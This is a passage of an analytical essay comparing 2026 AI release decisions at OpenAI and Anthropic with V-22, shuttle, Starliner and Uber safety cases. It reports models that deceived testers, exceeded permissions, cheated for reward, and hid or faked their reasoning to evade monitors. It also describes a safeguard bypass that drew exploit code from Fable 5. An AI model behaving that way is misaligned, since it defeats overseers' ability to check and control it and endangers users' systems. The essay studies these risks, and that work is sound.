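| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a rival | Google's conference the next day | Google's Gemini 3, three weeks earlier | Anthropic's lower prices |
| Reported concern inside OpenAI | Too little time for safety tests | Too little time to improve the model | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests |
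| Known results before the decision | Safe enough, on early data | Mixed on deception, no reported failure | Below OpenAI's safety bar |
| OpenAI's best available alternative | GPT-4 Turbo, six months old | GPT-5.1, one month old | GPT-6 Astra, under a month old |
| Decision | Launched | Launched | Scrapped |

The most obvious difference is that OpenAI had a bad test result in September 2026, whereas there is no good evidence that it knew GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 had failed a release gate and launched them anyway. We therefore can't conclude from the comparison that OpenAI would once have released a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison still shows why hurried testing matters, because a company that tests for a week is less likely to get a result that forces it to stop.

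OpenAI's rules had also changed. In 2024 the Preparedness Framework was new and focused on what a model could help people do. By September 2026 OpenAI counted a model's own misconduct as one of two ways a critical-level model might cause severe harm, and it had raised its standards after the Hugging Face attack. A model that exceeded its permissions was also more dangerous than in 2024, because GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected systems.

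Public scrutiny was much greater as well. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* linked to a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents. AI executives were due to meet President Trump on September 29, and the meeting led to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. That day, it would have been awkward for OpenAI to announce a model that its own researchers had found deceptive.

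Reece suspected that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper interview to prepare people for a conference without the new model. If so, the White House meeting and the conference help explain the timing of the announcement, but not necessarily the decision itself. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have quietly postponed an October launch, because it had not promised the public a date. But cancelling the model publicly gave OpenAI evidence of restraint to show the president the next day.

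OpenAI was also in a position to wait. It had just released GPT-6 Astra, and Reece thought that some customers had left for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 because it was cheap and nearly as good as Anthropic's best model. A cheaper model would address that problem more directly than a stronger flagship, and OpenAI had one ready. When it released GPT-4o, by contrast, it wanted to launch before a rival's conference and had no comparable new product to show instead.

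The planned stock listing could have pushed the decision either way. Investors would pay more for a company with better models, but an agent that damaged a customer's systems just before the listing could have been very expensive. That risk put OpenAI in a position similar to that of managers who think an accident is more likely than a delay to end their threatened project.

Most likely, the test results and the stricter rules led to the cancellation, and OpenAI accepted it more easily because it had little to lose by waiting. Scrutiny probably mattered mainly because it helped produce those rules in the summer. OpenAI would face a harder test if it got similar results for a model it badly needed, when it had no recent flagship to sell and a rival was clearly ahead.

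### Profits and the unreleased models

Many people doubt that OpenAI or its rivals would pass that test. Six days before the cancellation, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that critics thought the potential profits from faster progress would always outweigh safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and would have to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he did not believe AI could be scaled up safely.

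Others disagreed, including Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, who thought people could work out how to do it safely. Companies could also face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products, which would make caution more profitable. The cancellation is some evidence against the idea that companies always sacrifice safety. But it is only weak evidence about what they do when safety is expensive, because OpenAI lost a few weeks and still had two strong models to sell.

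By November the worry had spread to unreleased models. For *Scoop*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to control. Some staff thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

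The sources gave two technical reasons. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the monitors. A company that relies on such tests to decide whether to release a model could therefore approve a dangerous one even without time pressure.

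Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Some staff at AI companies thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are unnamed, their fears are about future decisions, and the article doesn't describe a particular test that executives cut. But the number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the concern as the view of a few unhappy employees.

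OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the models responsible had not been released. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain made a similar point when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, saying she wanted the company to develop its models safely both before and after they reach users.

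Some insiders nevertheless favoured keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also let a company earn money from a model that had never passed a review for public release, with its own staff deciding how much testing was enough.

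## Anthropic in 2026: the threat of losing government business

Seven months before OpenAI gave up a few weeks of sales by scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, its main competitor, Anthropic, risked losing a customer altogether. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, unless the company dropped two limits on military use. Anthropic kept the limits, and the government moved to cut ties. But in the same week Anthropic loosened a separate promise about pausing dangerous development. In June another department made it withdraw its two newest models.

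### The two limits and the deadline

Anthropic had worked with the military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. On February 15, after months of negotiation, a senior official said that everything was "on the table", including ending the partnership, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

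On Tuesday, February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum. Fortune (2026) reported that the deadline was 5:01 p.m. that Friday. A $200 million contract was at risk, according to a CNN story on KRDO's website. Hegseth also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and to force it to remove the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' work for national defence. Few threats in the other cases were as clear as this one, which had a named official, a date and a stated penalty.

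Amodei refused on February 26 in a statement that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). He gave a different reason for each limit. He thought current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. He had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. This limit therefore works rather like a release gate, although Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be.

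Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance even if the models worked perfectly. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that some of this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology. A contract for "all lawful purposes" would therefore have allowed the surveillance he opposed.

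### The government's argument

In remarks quoted by Fortune, Hegseth described the issue as one of control, saying that the department's AI would serve the department and would not be "woke". The senior official who spoke to Axios argued on more practical grounds that it is often unclear what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official said the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block one. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

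The point about unclear cases is serious. If software picks a target and a soldier has two seconds to veto it, people could reasonably disagree about whether the weapon is fully autonomous, and a commander would want the answer before a battle. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had not slowed the military's use of the company's models, so the argument was mostly about who would decide on future uses.

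Amodei thought two of Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The threats are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because a supplier's power over its product matters most when the customer can't do without that product.

The government's argument is a better reason to change suppliers than to apply the supply-chain label. At a hearing in May, a lawyer for Anthropic said the government could just not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The label also restricts contractors' use of Claude on military work. That restriction would make sense if officials feared that Anthropic might tamper with its models, but Amodei had promised to help another company take over without disrupting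 military operations, which a saboteur normally wouldn't do.

### The split between two courts

On February 27 President Trump announced that the government would cancel its contract with Anthropic, and Hegseth announced the designation later that day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The department eventually made two designations under different laws. Anthropic (2026) said in a court brief that it was challenging one in California and the other in Washington, DC.

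| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

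In August the California court found that the designation it was reviewing was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. The government then told the Washington court that the California ruling did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

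On September 25, the Washington appeals court upheld the other designation two to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

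### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted by PC Gamer) if safety work fell behind. The third version took effect on February 24, 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and no longer contains this general promise.

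The old promise, in the policy's second version, had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The table compares the two versions.

| | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause, unless the exception about rivals applied | Delay only in two situations |
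| Protection against theft of a model by a foreign state | Planned as a requirement for later models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Regular public reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company will delay a model capable enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In the first, Anthropic clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs.

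This leaves out a close race against at least one careless rival, when a promise to pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. In the race model described earlier, a leader can choose more safety the further ahead it is, and Anthropic's new commitments follow much the same pattern. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that is much weaker than promising to pause.

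### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing alone. It said that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. OpenAI had given a similar reason for its own clause about rivals.

Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests could not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer studies finished. Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

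Another problem with the old policy, which Williams and Freund mention, is that a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. GAO found much the same incentive in weapons programs. A strict requirement for release can make the evidence less reliable if the people who run the tests also stand to lose from a bad result.

Critics said Anthropic had given in to competition, and the company partly agreed. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure was an oversimplification but didn't seem wrong. He added that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

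Williams and Freund were less critical. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they thought the old promise had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that other companies might now weaken their policies. The new risk reports only partly make up for this, because Anthropic still largely judges itself. Its board must approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, but outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

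### The coincidence of dates

Anthropic released a weaker safety policy on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum, but there is no published evidence that the threat caused the revision. Gizmodo suspected a connection, finding it "hard not to read the change in that light". Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the two were unrelated, and CNN's source said the same.

There are also good reasons to think it didn't. Staff who worked on the revision say they had been pushing for it since about February 2025. Anthropic published a detailed safety roadmap and a first risk report with the policy, and it could hardly have written all three after Tuesday's meeting. The revision also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. He wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and two days later it refused.

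Anthropic had a more immediate reason to change the policy. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in detail how it had controlled the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a higher one. Anthropic could have chosen the publication date with the Pentagon in mind, but the revision looks like a response to competition and to tests that were getting harder to interpret, so it does not count as a response to threatened cancellation.

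### The June withdrawal

Anthropic's next conflict with the government was about too few safeguards. The Commerce Department's order barring foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

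The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

Even so, Anthropic made several changes before the models returned.

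- **Safeguards.** It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
- **Access.** Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went back to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on June 26. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.
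- **Cooperation.** Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, to give it staff time and computing power for joint research, and to expand testing by government experts before release.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the new classifier probably prevented little harm. The company had an interest in that conclusion, though it said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process. It argued that applying the order's standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

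The order gave Anthropic a reason to hurry, because the company could not sell either model until the government was satisfied. Anthropic finished the new classifier in less than three weeks, but before Fable 5 could return, it had to show the result to government testers, and a demonstration that only impressed customers would not have been enough. The threat led to more safeguards, even if Anthropic was right that they were not very useful.

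### Whether Anthropic could afford to refuse

The military was already using Claude, and Hegseth wanted fewer limits on its use, so the Pentagon dispute was not about an early release in the usual sense. The limit on autonomous weapons comes closest to a safety step that a threatened team might drop, because dropping it would have put Claude to a use that Anthropic thought it wasn't ready for.

Anthropic's other customers made refusing much easier. Amodei said the company had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue, probably more than the Pentagon contract was worth, by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On March 5, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers.

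In the release model, the better choice depends on how much of the company's value comes from military business. Suppose that share was 2% for Anthropic (an invented figure). Refusing would lose the company that 2%, while giving in would preserve all of its value unless an accident or scandal involving Claude ruined it. Refusing would therefore be better if the risk of ruin was above 2%. A start-up that depended on the military for 90% of its value would do better to give in unless the risk was above 90%.

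Anthropic could also lose business beyond the contract. Hegseth implied that no company that did business with the military could also do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and all three have military contracts. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that he had no legal power to go that far, but Amodei had refused before any court could rule on it. According to So's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (2026), Anthropic later told the Washington court that the designation was likely to affect its revenue and investors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges declined to pause the designation but agreed that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm".

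Other revenue explains why Anthropic could give up the contract, but not fully why it accepted the larger risk. Amodei may have meant what he said about surveillance and weapons. Giving in would also have damaged the company's reputation for caution, and Anthropic said that users, veterans and others in the industry had supported its position. Unlike many claims of restraint, Anthropic's does not depend only on the company's word, because the government punished it for refusing.

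The difference in cost may also help explain why Anthropic kept these limits in the same week that it dropped the promise to pause. The limits put one customer's business at risk, plus any other business the government managed to block. A long pause would have stopped Anthropic from improving the models it sold to everyone while its rivals kept improving theirs.

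## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite one of the most explicit threats in any of these cases, while V-22 managers cut flight tests years after the last serious attempt to cancel the aircraft. We would expect the opposite if fear of cancellation were the main reason people drop safety steps.

The table compares the cases. A strong link means that a document from the time, or the organisation itself, gave the threat or the rival as a reason for the change. A moderate link means that witnesses or investigators later said so. A weak link rests mostly on timing or on someone's general interest in hurrying.

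| Case | Threat | Who knew | Change to a safety step | Link | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 | Attempt to cancel it, 1989–92, over before the test cuts | Long-serving staff | Fewer and later flight tests | Weak | 19 deaths at Marana; program survived |
| Space station, Node 2 | Loss of support for the station's growth | Managers and staff | Smaller tests of the module | Strong | Module reached orbit in 2007 |
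| Shuttle, foam warning | The same | Managers and staff | Weaker label for the foam loss | Moderate | Loss of Columbia and seven crew |
| Webb | House committee's proposal to end funding, 2011 | Public | No dropped final checks | None | Late launch; telescope works |
| Starliner | General worry about its future | Managers at NASA and Boeing | Crewed flight without full thruster qualification | Moderate | Thruster failures; crew returned on Dragon |
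| Uber | Possible closure by the chief executive | Unit's leaders, say unnamed employees | One operator instead of two; limits on hard braking | Weak | Elaine Herzberg's death |
| GPT-4o | None; competition | Leaders and staff | Hurried tests | Moderate, for competition | Release |
| GPT-5.2 | None; competition | Leaders and staff | None known | None | Release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None; competition | Leaders and staff | None | None | No release |
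| Anthropic, military limits | Loss of government business | Public | None | None | Limits kept; legal dispute |
| Anthropic, pause policy | None; competition | Leaders and staff | No general promise to pause | Strong, for competition | New policy in force |
| Anthropic, June order | Government bar on foreigners' access | Public | Extra safeguards | Strong | Both models returned, one to limited users |

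The Node 2 tests are the only case with a definite threat, a weaker safety step and strong evidence linking the two. Even there, the threat was to the station's growth, not its existence, and there is no sign that the smaller tests hurt anyone.

### How safety steps shrink

People on these projects rarely cancelled a whole test programme. GAO wrote that V-22 tests were "deleted, deferred, or simulated", but managers deleted individual test conditions and kept a smaller programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that by December 2002 NASA was skipping or deferring some tests it had once called requirements. OpenAI squeezed its GPT-4o tests into about a week.

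Managers can also weaken a safety step by changing or delaying how they classify a problem. NASA reclassified the shuttle's foam problem, and it took more than 20 months to call Starliner's flight a mishap. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that Isaacman blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on track.

These smaller changes are easier to make because a manager can often shorten a test without asking anyone senior, and the shorter test still produces a result to show reviewers. Each change may also have a sensible reason. Someone who counted only cancelled tests would therefore find few and might conclude that the projects had been careful.

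Good engineers also shorten tests, as Webb's reviewers did when they recommended less time in the cold chamber. To tell a shortcut from an improvement, we need to know what the original test was meant to reveal and whether the new one could still reveal it. Webb's reviewers had checked this for the shorter cold test, but the smaller V-22 test programme left pilots unsure what would happen in a fast descent.

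### Dates, victims, rivals and outsiders

The contrast between Node 2 and Webb suggests that a fixed date is more dangerous than one managers can move. But Starliner's launch date moved repeatedly, and the delays did not make the flight much safer.

NASA's behaviour in 2002 also shows that a deadline doesn't always override safety concerns. That summer, NASA grounded the whole shuttle fleet after finding cracks in the liners of fuel lines, although this used up time it needed for Node 2. The Board thought NASA had handled the problem well. A few months later, NASA kept flying after the foam warning. The deadline hadn't changed, but managers thought cracks could destroy a shuttle and foam could not. A fixed date probably does the most damage when people already consider a warning minor.

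Who would suffer from an accident seems to matter in a similar way. Uber's cars put pedestrians at risk both before and after Herzberg's death, but afterward another death would probably have ended the unit, and the unit restored its safeguards. Uber also had new safety managers and needed Pennsylvania's permission to drive, which may also explain the change. Webb's managers were careful when a failure would have damaged the project but hurt almost nobody. But the shuttle program also had a great deal to lose, and managers who don't expect an accident have little reason to think about who would suffer from it.

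Competition can have a similar effect to a threat to a project's existence. OpenAI hurried the GPT-4o tests and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause when neither company faced closure. The station's managers cut tests even though it had no rival. Uber's unit faced both pressures, and no two cases are similar enough to show which is stronger. For the V-22's managers, a late program and a lack of spare money may have been enough without either pressure.

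In both the V-22 and Starliner cases, decisions made inside the program were less cautious than later ones made outside it. V-22 managers cut the descent tests. After the crashes, the Pentagon moved the production decision from the Navy to officials under the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Pete Aldridge. FlightGlobal reported that Aldridge still had "some doubts" about the aircraft and thought only more flight tests could settle them. The new tests were to be more comprehensive than those in the earlier plan, and pilots could start each block only after finishing the one before. The program did more testing even though it was in more danger of cancellation than when its managers had cut the tests. Starliner's program accepted the thruster risk before launch, and a wider group at NASA later decided against using the capsule to bring the crew home.

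In both programs, however, outsiders gained influence only after a visible failure, when the insiders might have become more careful anyway. Formal separation is also not enough. The shuttle's safety staff depended on the program for much of their funding, and the Board found that they were largely silent during Columbia's last flight. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra even though no outsider is known to have forced it to.

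### Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan has a different explanation of why organisations take such risks. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended delaying the launch because of the cold.

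The usual explanation for the Challenger disaster was that NASA needed income from launching commercial satellites, so its managers overrode the engineers and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she at first saw it as the work of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She changed her mind after reading NASA's records.

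*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes how Vaughan used more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even in the three most controversial apparent violations. For example, a waiver was a formal NASA procedure, as Vaughan explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had thought that managers recklessly "waived" safety requirements.

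Her explanation starts with the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. They expected some damage, because the shuttle was a new design and had to fly many times. Most flights caused no damage to the boosters. When damage did appear, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate that much damage. They then judged later damage against what they had already accepted. This process, the normalization of deviance, never required anyone to decide to take a large risk.

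A run of safe flights could easily mislead NASA. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, put the chance of failure at around 1% per flight. At that rate, NASA had a 79% chance of completing all 24 shuttle flights before the accident safely.

Vaughan accepts that the schedule mattered. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent, cheap flights that would largely pay for themselves. She argues that this promise affected engineers as well as managers "at a prerational level", shaping what seemed reasonable before anyone weighed the pros and cons. Halting flights for months of tests seemed hard to justify when the calculations showed an acceptable risk. She thinks the political leaders who made the bargain helped create the conditions for the accident, although they meant no harm either.

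People outside the group might have noticed the trend, but with 60 million parts in the shuttle, senior reviewers relied on the group's own analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organisation's size and division of labour hid the problem without anyone concealing it.

The same thing happened on the night before the launch. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. NASA managers found mistakes in the engineers' charts and challenged them harshly. Morton Thiokol's managers then left the line for a private discussion and came back recommending launch, against their engineers' advice. People at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere had expected the launch to be called off. According to Vaughan, all but one of the engineers expected more damage but not a catastrophe, and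 the one who feared a catastrophe said nothing.

Vaughan's evidence makes a deliberate gamble unlikely, but following the rules does not explain why managers chose the riskier of two options that the rules allowed. Morton Thiokol could have stood by its engineers, but it changed its recommendation after its customer objected. Vaughan also cites Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that costs and benefits had been carefully weighed. But people seldom write down that they are gambling with someone else's life, so the lack of such records is weak evidence that they weren't. The shuttle program she describes was under pressure to fly often but was not about to be cancelled, so her study can show how people come to accept a danger but not how they would respond to a threat to end their project.

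### Where each explanation fits

The shuttle's foam loss fits Vaughan's account best. NASA had tolerated it for two decades, and the Board found no series of documents showing growing concern like the one the booster engineers had left. The Board also rejected the comparison with Russian roulette, because someone playing that game knows that death might be imminent. Vaughan's account also fits Starliner's thrusters, which had failed on two flights that landed safely, and the fast descents that the V-22 and other military helicopter programs left untested.

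The incentive account fits better when people knew what they were giving up. The station's managers listed smaller tests as a way to protect the Node 2 date. The V-22 squadron commander told his staff to lie because the program was in jeopardy. In the argument over Starliner's return, everyone knew the thrusters had failed, yet some managers still seemed to be lobbying for the capsule. According to NASASpaceflight's (2026) summary, the investigators found that the wish for two spacecraft sometimes put "program viability over safety".

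Uber is harder to classify. Its engineers seem to have sincerely believed that hard braking was dangerous. But they limited it within days of a new goal for smoother rides, which is too fast to be the slow drift Vaughan describes. GPT-4o doesn't fit her account well either, because OpenAI had adopted its testing rules only five months earlier.

The two explanations can also work together. In the release model, a team gains from releasing early if an accident seems less likely than cancellation. Managers who put the risk of an accident at 5% and the risk of cancellation at 3% would wait. If they lowered their estimate of the accident risk to 1% after a few safe flights, the same 3% risk of cancellation would be enough to make them go ahead. They wouldn't feel that they were gambling, although the real danger would be unchanged.

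The Board wrote that small risks add up until managers lose track of the total and "are, in fact, gambling". One employee said of the Node 2 deadline that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does". If the employee is right, asking managers whether the threat influenced them will not show whether it did, because they could honestly say no and be wrong.

### Hindsight and the missing projects

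After the Challenger accident, two investigators compared the temperature at every launch with the damage to the boosters and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the same data the night before the launch but did not make that comparison. The danger looks obvious now because we know which comparison to make. Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. Webb worked, so its delays seem wise, but nobody knows whether it would have failed without the extra checks.

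The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because most of the detailed records come from inquiries into failures. GAO's annual audits of Webb, by contrast, recorded what managers were doing before anyone knew how the project would end.

A fair sample would start with every project of a certain kind, such as all large spacecraft begun in a 20-year period, including those that were cancelled. Researchers would date each threat of cancellation from budget proposals and contract notices, then compare the threatened projects with others at the same stage. They would also need each project's test plan from before the threat, so that someone who didn't know the project's outcome could judge whether later changes had weakened the plan.

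The sample would have to be large. If 20% of unthreatened projects and 40% of threatened ones weakened a safety step, researchers would need about 80 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If only 30% of threatened projects did so, they would need about 290 of each. Few fields have that many large projects, so researchers might have to study smaller ones, such as software systems or medical devices.

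Nobody seems to have drawn such a sample. Guedj and Scharfstein's study of cancer drugs came fairly close, because it included the failures, but it did not measure skipped safety steps. Grabosky's 17 cases all involved misconduct, so they can't show how often organisations under pressure behave well.

Webb is a counterexample to the claim that a threatened project will always rush. But one case can't show how often threatened projects wait, and the threat to Webb had weakened by the time its managers faced their hardest choice in 2018.

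The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence about threatened projects, because OpenAI was not under threat. It shows that a company with strong rivals can stop after a bad test result when it loses fairly little by stopping. Gangwar noted that OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only the week before. We know about the cancellation only because OpenAI confirmed it. Other companies may have shelved dangerous models without telling anyone, in which case public records make restraint look rarer than it is.

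## Remedies and their costs

Nobody has measured how often teams threatened with cancellation drop safety steps, so anyone choosing a remedy has to weigh its drawbacks against a risk of unknown size. Some remedies take the release decision away from people who depend on the project's survival. Others reduce what those people lose by delaying a release, but this is expensive for the funder and could keep bad projects going.

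### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

A stopping rule states in advance which results will end a project or send it back for redesign. People write it early, when admitting that the project might fail is still easy. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation in the laboratory. People put less money into a failing product if they had set a minimum target beforehand, if a bad result was less threatening to them, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than its outcome. The last effect may not replicate. The entry *Deescalation strategies* in FORRT's replication database lists a 2021 attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues as failed, although their materials closely resembled the originals.

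A stopping rule may also do little if the people who must obey it wrote it. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to withdraw a new product that was failing. Executives who chose their own stopping rule at launch were not much more willing to quit. Giving them a ready-made rule at launch worked better, and bringing in someone new for the later decision worked slightly better still, but neither removed the bias toward continuing. This is discouraging because AI companies mostly write their own safety frameworks, although losing money on a product is a different problem from releasing a dangerous one.

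A new decision-maker should find it easier to stop because someone else made the earlier choice. Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, had students try to circle a target percentage of the "a"s in a short text within a minute. Those who failed could divide two more minutes between the old goal and a new task. Students who had set the goal themselves gave it 71% of the time, and those who had received it from someone else gave it 60%. A third group took over a predecessor's failed goal and gave it 51%. Only the difference between 71% and 51% was statistically significant.

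Keil and Mähring (2010), in *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?*, describe a bank they call EuroBank, which brought in new people twice, with different results. The expected cost of its new deposit system rose from 8 million to 25 million. The steering committee replaced the project manager, but the new one lacked the necessary skills, and nobody settled what the system was supposed to do. Committee members later voted unanimously to continue, which committed them further. Then the IT director proposed scrapping the system, and the bank's incoming chief executive held a hearing. The project stopped normal work for a month and cut every non-essential function, and the bank ended up with a reliable system. The chief executive had much more power than the replacement project manager, including the power to stop the project, and had no need to defend its history.

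However, successors are not always more willing to stop. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) gave 123 employees with managerial experience a problem modelled on their own engineering firm. In the problem, the firm had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a customer, and would probably lose the sale. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for stopping. The table shows how many chose to continue.

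| | Told the first decision was sound | Told it was poor |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the first decision | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Took over from a predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

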